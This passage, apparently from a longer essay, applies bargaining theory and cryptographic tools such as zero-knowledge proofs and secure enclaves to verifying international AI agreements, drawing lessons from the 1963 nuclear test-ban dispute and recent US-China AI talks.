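A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. If A wins with probability 0.55 when it attacks first but only 0.3 when B does, A needs at least 0.45 of the territory to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 0.6, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself, but it narrows the bargaining range and so makes the other problems worse.

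Proofs can't remedy either problem, and better information may even convince a state to attack now. This objection applies to a 2016 proposal for comparing two states' AI capabilities under homomorphic encryption, which is meant to prevent wars that begin when a state misjudges its rival's strength. Each state would give the other an encrypted copy of its best system. Both would run the systems on test problems generated from a random number that neither controlled, and they would learn only which system performed better. The proposal assumes that states would submit their best systems, because a state that submitted a poor one would learn little from losing. But a state could do so deliberately to make its rival overconfident. A state that learned it was ahead might also decide to strike before the other caught up, and test performance may be a poor measure of military usefulness.

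*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem than to private information. If that is right, states could reliably compare their capabilities and still face the larger danger, which is the commitment problem.

### Why a better negotiating procedure is not enough

The example lets A make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which seems a crude way to negotiate. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983, for a problem in trade, that no procedure can entirely overcome private information. Their theorem concerns a seller and a buyer who each know privately what an item is worth to them. It assumes that:

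- both are risk-neutral
- their values come independently from continuous, overlapping ranges, so neither knows in advance whether a trade makes sense
- each may walk away
- nobody else subsidises the deal

Under these conditions, no procedure leads to a trade in every case where the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The buyer gains by understating its value and the seller by overstating its own, so some of these trades fail. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure achieves about 84% of the possible gains.

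The theorem doesn't apply directly to Fearon's crisis, where both sides know that some settlement is better than war. But similar reasoning gives a limit for the example. A procedure that always kept the peace would have to give a weak B as much as a strong one, since the weak B could otherwise imitate the strong one. That share must be at least 0.5, which leaves A with at most 0.5. War against a B of unknown strength is worth

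0.6w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.3w

to A. When w is above 2/3, this is more than 0.5, so A would rather fight than accept any procedure that guarantees peace. When w is between 0.4 and 2/3, a mediator who proposed an equal split could prevent the war, but A prefers to gamble if it can make its own offer.

Agreement is easier when war would be more destructive. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, giving B a share of 0.4 would satisfy both sides at any value of w. Citing the theorem, Fearon likewise suggests that private information may be harder to overcome when the bargaining range is small.

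All of this assumes that A cannot verify B's statements about its strength. If B can prove its strength, a weak B can no longer imitate a strong one, and A can offer each the right amount.

### Disclosure on condition

A state sometimes can't prove its strength without revealing other secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could admit a rival's inspectors to show that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn which of two locations is its weak point. If the rival had to guess the location, it would not attack the weak point, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If it knew the location, it would attack. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war may follow even though it could have proved its strength.

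One proposed solution is to make disclosure depend on the other side's commitments. Each country chooses a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other's device before acting. One country's device might disclose that country's military strength and accept an agreed division of the disputed territory only if the other's device accepts the same division and rules out attacking any weak point this reveals. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and carries out a punishment.

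DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it and kept their secrets from it. These outcomes include the efficient ones, in which no party could do better without another doing worse. Earlier work on conditional commitments without verifiable disclosure covered only outcomes in which no party could gain by lying about its secret. Verifiable disclosure makes lying impossible, which removes both this restriction and the kind of limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found.

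The theorem assumes that disclosed information is verifiably true, commitments are binding, the devices can examine each other, and the parties share a source of random numbers to coordinate their actions. The parties also need to agree on which of many efficient outcomes to aim for. Otherwise, two strong negotiators might arrive with devices that each demand 60% of the territory.

There is also a risk of circularity, since each program may wait for the other to cooperate first. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with programs that simulate each other and, with a small probability ε, cooperate without checking. A party that tries to exploit this can gain at most

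u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff in the game. With ε = 0.01, that is about 2% of u.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different parties' commitments may be incompatible. The code may also contain the secret that the party wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only the agreed results. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. They describe their framework as an ideal standard that neither human institutions nor AI systems can currently meet.

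In the paper's war example, a zero-knowledge proof that revealed only a country's strength would make conditional disclosure mostly unnecessary, because the rival would never learn the country's weak point. The paper acknowledges that partial disclosure is sometimes enough. Conditional disclosure is more useful when the two sides can't reduce strength to a precise claim and the rival has to see everything before it can judge.

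### Hiding the terms of an offer

A may have secrets too. If A publishes the rule it will use to respond to B's demands, B may be able to work out how much A fears a war. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, show how to commit to such a rule, which they call a mechanism, without revealing it.

They illustrate the problem with a story about the poet Goethe, who wanted to find out what a publisher would pay for a poem. Goethe left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for a bid. The lawyer leaked the price, and the publisher could then bid exactly that amount. Zero-knowledge proofs can take the lawyer's place. Applied to the crisis, the procedure might look like this:

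1. A seals the share it is willing to give B, say 0.45, and proves that the rule has agreed properties, for example that B can't gain by misstating its minimum.
2. B states the lowest share it would accept.
3. If B's minimum is 0.45 or less, B gets 0.45. If it is higher, A proves that its sealed offer was too low, without revealing how low.

B has no reason to exaggerate, because its demand determines only whether there is a deal, not how much it gets.

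Canetti and colleagues prove that a protocol of this kind exists for any mechanism and any number of players. The protocol hides the mechanism. If an observer sees two runs with the same statements and outcomes but different mechanisms, they can guess which run used which mechanism with probability at most 1/2 + ε. If the mechanism's author departs from it, the players will notice with probability at least 1 − ε. Both guarantees assume that certain computational problems are hard and that nobody has exceptionally large computing power.

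The protocol protects A's secrets but not B's, since B has to state its minimum. It doesn't verify that minimum but relies on a rule that makes lying unprofitable, so the limit on peaceful procedures still applies. For example, if w is 0.8, A would seal a low offer, and a strong B would still fight. As with treaty verification, the protocol reveals a breach but doesn't punish it.

### AI agents that negotiate in secret

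A seller of an idea has the same difficulty as a state with a secret weapon. The buyer won't pay before seeing the idea and has no need to pay afterwards, a problem economists call Arrow's information paradox. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents representing the two sides meet inside a secure enclave, inspect the idea and bargain over it. The enclave releases the idea and the payment together if the agents reach a deal, and deletes everything if they don't.

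In their model, an invention is worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. Without the buyer, the seller can earn α₀ω from the invention, where α₀ is at most 1. If the seller shows the buyer any part of the invention, the buyer can take that part without paying, so the seller shows nothing and the buyer gets nothing.

With the enclave, the negotiation runs as follows:

1. Both sides agree to use it. If either refuses, they are back in the original situation.
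2. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
3. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the buyer gets the invention and the seller gets the money. If either leaves, the enclave deletes the session.

The agents split the gains from the deal equally, which leads to a price of

P = ω(1 + α₀)/2.

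If an invention is worth 0.8 to the buyer and the seller could earn 0.4 from it without a deal, the price is 0.6 and the buyer gains 0.2. By the main theorem, full disclosure and a sale at this price is the only equilibrium if the agents faithfully represent their owners and the enclave is secure enough for an invention of this value. Both sides do better than they would without the enclave.

Stephenson and colleagues then relax both conditions. To make theft harder, they divide the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that a set number of providers would have to collude to steal it. The secret is safe as long as the providers' expected gain from stealing it is smaller than the expected penalty for being caught. If the invention is worth more than this limit, the seller discloses only the part that the enclaves can protect. The agents may also make mistakes. The seller's agent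 can reject a price that is too low, and the buyer's budget limits overpayment. In one example, the buyer still gains on average with pricing errors of up to 0.6 with a budget limit, compared with 0.4 without one.

Stephenson and colleagues prefer enclaves to zero-knowledge proofs for two main reasons. First, a buyer has to know what to ask. A seller could prove that its product lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel without revealing that the product is an elephant, not the forklift the buyer expects. An agent that sees the product can work out which questions matter. Second, a proven claim can itself be valuable. During the Second World War, an announcement that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. Each additional proof also takes computation, and proving every relevant property might effectively reveal the invention.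 Program obfuscation would let the agents run inside scrambled code without special hardware, but Stephenson and colleagues consider it still largely theoretical.

The first reason applies especially to military strength. A proof that B has 500 missiles doesn't show whether they would get through A's defences. An agent that could read B's plans, compare them with A's own secret plans and ask follow-up questions might produce a much better forecast. In the numerical example, the agents would find that B is strong and divide the savings from peace equally, which gives B 0.6. The governments would see only this division, from which A would learn that B is strong but not why. B would therefore keep its advantage if the talks later collapsed.

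This depends on A's agent forgetting what it saw. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies such forgetting using an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories and that other players can see someone take. In one example, an American agent in the Soviet Union wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents. The KGB will not pay for a list it cannot check, but once it has read the list, it no longer needs to pay. The sale could go ahead if the KGB could inspect the list and reliably forget it after refusing to buy. A person cannot prove they have forgotten something, but an AI agent in an enclave could if the hardware prevents it from keeping a copy. Schlegel and Sun add that disclosure followed by deletion may change what others can infer from silence, because the usual analysis of unravelling assumes that nobody can take a disclosure back.

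The hardware is an obvious weakness for rival states, since researchers with physical access have already broken the leading enclaves. Stephenson and colleagues rely on penalties to deter theft, but a rival's war plans might be worth more to a government than any penalty it could impose on a chipmaker. The enclave also can't verify that the plans are real. B could load plans that include missiles and troops it doesn't have, and an agent with access only to files would have difficulty detecting this without evidence from inspectors or satellites.

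A's leaders would also have to give up territory on the recommendation of an agent that can no longer give its reasons. They could test the agent beforehand on historical wars and simulated crises, but they could not review its judgement in the actual crisis. An enclave can exchange a file for a payment in one step, but it can't transfer territory or stop A from demanding more later.

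## The 1963 test-ban dispute and how much verification is enough

Even a good verification system will miss some violations, so governments have to decide how much risk they can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the episode as a warning for AI agreements. He argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert.

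### What seismology could not settle

Seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. Inspectors could settle a doubtful case by visiting the site, but they could also use the visit to spy.

A made-up example shows what was at stake between three inspections and seven. Suppose seismometers recorded 100 ambiguous events in a year, ten of which were secret tests. If inspectors picked events at random and always recognised a test site, the probability that three inspections would find at least one test is

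1 − C(90, 3)/C(100, 3) ≈ 0.27.

With seven inspections, the chance of finding a test is 53%. Better seismology could matter more than extra inspections. If seismologists could rule out 80 of the 90 earthquakes, three inspections among the remaining 20 events would have an 89% chance of finding a test. No calculation can establish whether a 27% chance is enough, because that depends on how much a hidden series of tests would help the cheating state and how much that state would lose if caught.

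Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher argues that the ability to monitor a treaty doesn't by itself determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, because instruments have detection limits and evasion has costs. Political actors then choose a position within that range, and some of them use real uncertainty to block an agreement.

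The strongest argument available to opponents of a test ban was cavity decoupling, in which a state sets off a bomb inside a large underground cavity to weaken the vibrations. The effect is real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction work and the other traces a test would leave. If a network could identify explosions of one kiloton or more, a cavity that made explosions look a tenth of their size would let a state hide tests of almost ten kilotons, and a factor of a hundred would raise that to almost 100 kilotons. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and insist that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters could point out how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed and what would happen to a state that was caught.

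Daley expects the same contest over limits on AI training. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared run the system must detect, how reliably and how soon. They would also need a rule for calculating the total size of a run that a developer had split among several companies. Some objections would expose real defects, while others would be attempts to defeat the treaty through engineering requirements. Those who can present each hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable have the advantage.

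### Daley's feedback loop

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. The agreement would limit surprise without restricting capability. Both sides would have reason to join only if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent, because a state that expected a decisive lead would lose part of its advantage by giving warning.

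Even with a shared interest in warning, monitoring could undermine itself in the following way:

1. A state fears that monitoring data will expose its secrets, so it restricts them.
2. The restricted data leave its rival less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to raise the standard of adequate verification.
4. Meeting the higher standard takes more access, which increases the original fear of espionage.

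Better analysis can speed up the loop and make an agreement harder to reach. A program that finds hidden training runs in chip records can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise them for war. A state has to consider what its rival might infer from stored records with future software as well as today's.

The strength of the loop depends on the technology. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Frontier AI falls in between. A training cluster is a large industrial site with a visible power supply, but it may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence agencies at once.

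This suggests a remedy that needs no cryptography. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors have fewer unrelated secrets to see. This separation would not protect secrets inside the AI data centre, and governments that wanted to use the same chips for military work would lose some flexibility.

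### How permitted answers give away a secret

Daley's own requirement for monitoring is "filterability". It must be possible to separate the fact a rival needs from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Zero-knowledge proofs seem ideal for this, but the permitted answers can still leak other information.

Some of this leakage is unavoidable because a verifier must learn something to tell genuine cases from fakes. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) calculates the minimum for systems that check whether a human wrote a text. If a check accepts every genuine case and 5.8% of fakes, its result must reveal at least 0.81 bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

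One bit may be harmless, but the answers accumulate. Suppose a state seals a number between 1 and 1,024, and its rival may ask "Is the number at most T?" for any T. If the number is 700, the questions could go like this:

| Question | T | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | no | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | yes | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | no | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | yes | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | no | 673–704 |
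| 6 | 688 | no | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | no | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | yes | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | no | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | no | 700 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers are always enough. The state could support every answer with a perfect zero-knowledge proof and still reveal the secret. The questions also don't have to be about the same number. *AVPKEET* (2026), a paper on comparing encrypted data, notes that someone who combines repeated queries can still draw inferences from individually protected records.

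The simplest remedy is to fix the questions in the treaty. If the rival may ask only whether the number is at most 800, a "yes" leaves 800 possibilities, however often the rival asks about the same sealed number. But the rival then can't tell whether the state is far below the limit or about to cross it, and can't adjust the question when circumstances change. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, then after three years a run at an eighth of the limit could produce a model the limit was meant to catch. The rival would have to renegotiate the treaty to ask about smaller runs.

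Alternatively, the treaty could let the rival choose its questions but limit their number. A set of k yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2ᵏ ways. If all 1,024 values are equally likely beforehand, the rival's chance of naming the right one is at most 2ᵏ/1,024, or 0.8% for three questions. The limit has to cover all the questions asked while the number stays secret, because at three questions a year the rival would learn an unchanging number in the fourth year. The rival might also have no questions left when a satellite image raises a new suspicion.

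*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) applies such a limit to an AI auditor that reads secret files inside a secure enclave and answers true-or-false questions about them. Its query budget caps leakage at about 80 bits per session, which is very little compared with a large body of software but enough to reveal eight numbers between 1 and 1,024. The number of bits also doesn't measure how important the leaked information is, since a single bit could reveal which of two bases is weaker.

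A third remedy is noise. Suppose a random process reverses each answer with probability 1/4. The rival then needs at least about 53 answers to find the secret number reliably, but a single answer about compliance is wrong a quarter of the time. The rival could ask the same question nine times and take the majority, which would be right 95% of the time. But if the treaty allows repetition, the rival can also use it to find the secret number. If the treaty forbids repetition, the doubt about compliance remains.

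A single hidden offset avoids the problem of repetition. The state adds a random number between −50 and 50 to its secret at the start and answers every question using the sum. Even unlimited questions then leave about 100 possible values for the secret. The rival must accept sums up to 50 above the limit to avoid accusing an honest state, so a state that exceeds the limit by 50 passes about half the time. The state must not choose the offset alone, since it could pick −50. It could instead seal one random number before the rival supplies another, combine the two to get the offset, and prove that it used that offset.

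All these remedies reduce leakage by giving the rival less assurance. Researchers can measure how much leakage and how much assurance a particular check requires. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measures and reduces leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but cautions that this work doesn't establish filterability for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state.

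### Whether zero-knowledge proofs break the loop

Zero-knowledge proofs address the step in the loop where restricted data leads to doubt. If a state keeps its chip records secret, its rival must otherwise guess what the chips did. A zero-knowledge proof lets the state keep the records secret while proving that no declared run in them exceeded the limit. For a narrow claim about authentic data, this breaks the loop by assuring the rival without giving it access to the records.

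The doubt then shifts to what the proof doesn't cover. Network taps like those Cankaya proposes would make false records harder to produce, but searching for undeclared data centres requires the access that states fear most. Opponents of a treaty could also cite the forged proof that passed Google's checking program, or the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026, much as earlier opponents cited underground cavities. Part of their argument would be correct, and answering it would require each side to let the other examine its software and equipment.

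Proofs can still make an agreement possible by widening the gap between the minimum and maximum openness that Coe and Vaynman describe. Suppose the ordinary inspections a state will tolerate give a 60% chance of detecting a violation, and proofs raise this to 85% without leaking more information. A rival that requires 80% would now sign. If its legislature then demands 95%, 85% is no longer enough. Zero-knowledge methods therefore slow Daley's loop, but they can't stop it while the standard for adequate verification can keep rising.

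The main doubt in 1963 was whether a vibration in the ground came from an earthquake or a bomb, and cryptography could not have done much to resolve it. A signed seismometer reading would prove where the data came from, but a scientist would still have to interpret the data.

### More hopeful readings

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) draws a more optimistic conclusion from nuclear history. Baker examined agreements on non-proliferation, American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

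Earlier systems did fail. International inspectors focused on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. Baker notes that all the strongest systems followed weaker ones. Non-proliferation inspections, for example, began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. Limited access sets precedents that make further access acceptable, which is the reverse of the loop Daley describes.

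States also disclosed more than one might expect. Nearly all revealed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI chips would be manageable if states developed affordable inspection methods that protect secrets and set up an initial, incomplete monitoring system with the legal authority to expand quickly.

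The record shows that Daley's loop is not inevitable, but the record may also make verification look easier than it is, because undetected violations would not appear among the known failures. A system that caught all three of three attempted violations could still have a true detection rate as low as 37%, since at that rate it would catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³). The record also consists mainly of treaties that states concluded. The comprehensive ban that failed in 1963 never had a verification system to assess.

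In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) question the comparison between nuclear and AI verification. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. The sensor for the 1987 missile treaty, for example, measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Their objection applies more to limits on what models can do than to the limits on chips or computation that Baker discusses.

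Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful because both sides can examine a program line by line and confirm that it passes on only the agreed result, which they can't do with a human inspector. Harack thinks existing secure enclaves are good enough to start with for commercial AI. The book cites the trial by OpenMined, the UK's AI institute and Anthropic, although that trial involved no real secrets.

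Harack doubts that today's enclaves could keep state secrets from a great power. Harack instead proposes checking sealed records later in a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee, which resembles Cankaya's sealed facility. Harack estimates that a complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The states would still have to limit what the results reveal and agree on how much checking is enough.

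Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. Gallagher's history suggests that politics also determines which agreements count as verifiable. Better tools would help most where governments already want a deal and secrecy is the main obstacle.

### What 31 agreements have in common

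A scoring exercise at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre offers some evidence on the role of politics. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, rates the verification provisions of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. Of the six features in the score, the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access count most, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. The other two are the inspectors' independence and provisions for national monitoring, such as satellites.

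| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet strategic weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | American and Russian strategic weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
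| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no verification system, even though biological weapons are extremely dangerous. Miars and colleagues attribute such exceptions to the political conditions of the negotiations. In their view, the American-Soviet treaties scored high because both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks.

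The ranking supports Gallagher's view that danger alone doesn't determine how much verification states accept, but it can't confirm the explanation. It came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, whose participants chose the weights. The scores describe provisions on paper, not how often inspectors would catch a violation. Deeper access also raises a score, so a treaty that used zero-knowledge proofs to get the same assurance with less access could score lower, although it would be easier for states to accept.

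A companion study of the same agreements, Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, found that the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral treaties. Cryptographic methods, which need no third party, suit this arrangement. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) adds that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. States would then not need to accuse one another, but negotiators would still have to agree on what level of activity triggers an inspection.

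### Testing before a treaty

Scientists later did much of the technical work that was missing in 1963. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 incorporated their ideas. The treaty's monitoring network has 300 stations that detect sound waves, vibrations and airborne particles. The treaty would also allow on-site inspections of suspicious events, but Baker notes that it is not on course to enter into force. States therefore have the sensor data but not the right to on-site inspections, which they argued about in 1963.

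Joint testing can narrow the range of assumptions open to either side. If scientists from both countries measure how much a cavity weakens vibrations and get a factor of ten, it is harder for an opponent to assume a factor of a hundred. For AI, Daley wants government agencies, laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists to test what each monitoring system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The testers should agree in advance on the attacks to simulate, disclose their funding, let others repeat the tests and report the uncertainty in their results. A panel that both sides trust could study the most sensitive attacks in private and publish only its conclusions.

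Residual leakage would suit early trials because neither state has to use real secrets. One team could seal invented chip records, and the other could reconstruct as much of them as possible by combining the permitted answers with satellite images and power data. The states could then base a query limit on what the second team learned.

Negotiators of AI agreements can't wait 20 years for results. Daley notes that the Group of Scientific Experts worked within an established system of arms control. For AI, he recommends short rounds of testing that could begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises. Monitoring also has to detect a forbidden training run before the developer has trained and copied the model, or the other state gets no advance warning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that simpler, low-tech methods will be critical if states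 need verification soon.

### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but their announced commitments don't include verification. Roytburg (2026) reported on 24 September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. At a summit in Washington that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange is due by November. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

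In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. Verifying compliance would be difficult even with good cryptography. A state could prove that every attack order in a sealed log carried an officer's digital signature, but not that the officer had done more than approve a machine's recommendation.

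Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. The incident channel is one such measure. The dialogue could also arrange joint tests of monitoring equipment. These tests would not require either government to accept a limit or decide in advance how much verification is enough.
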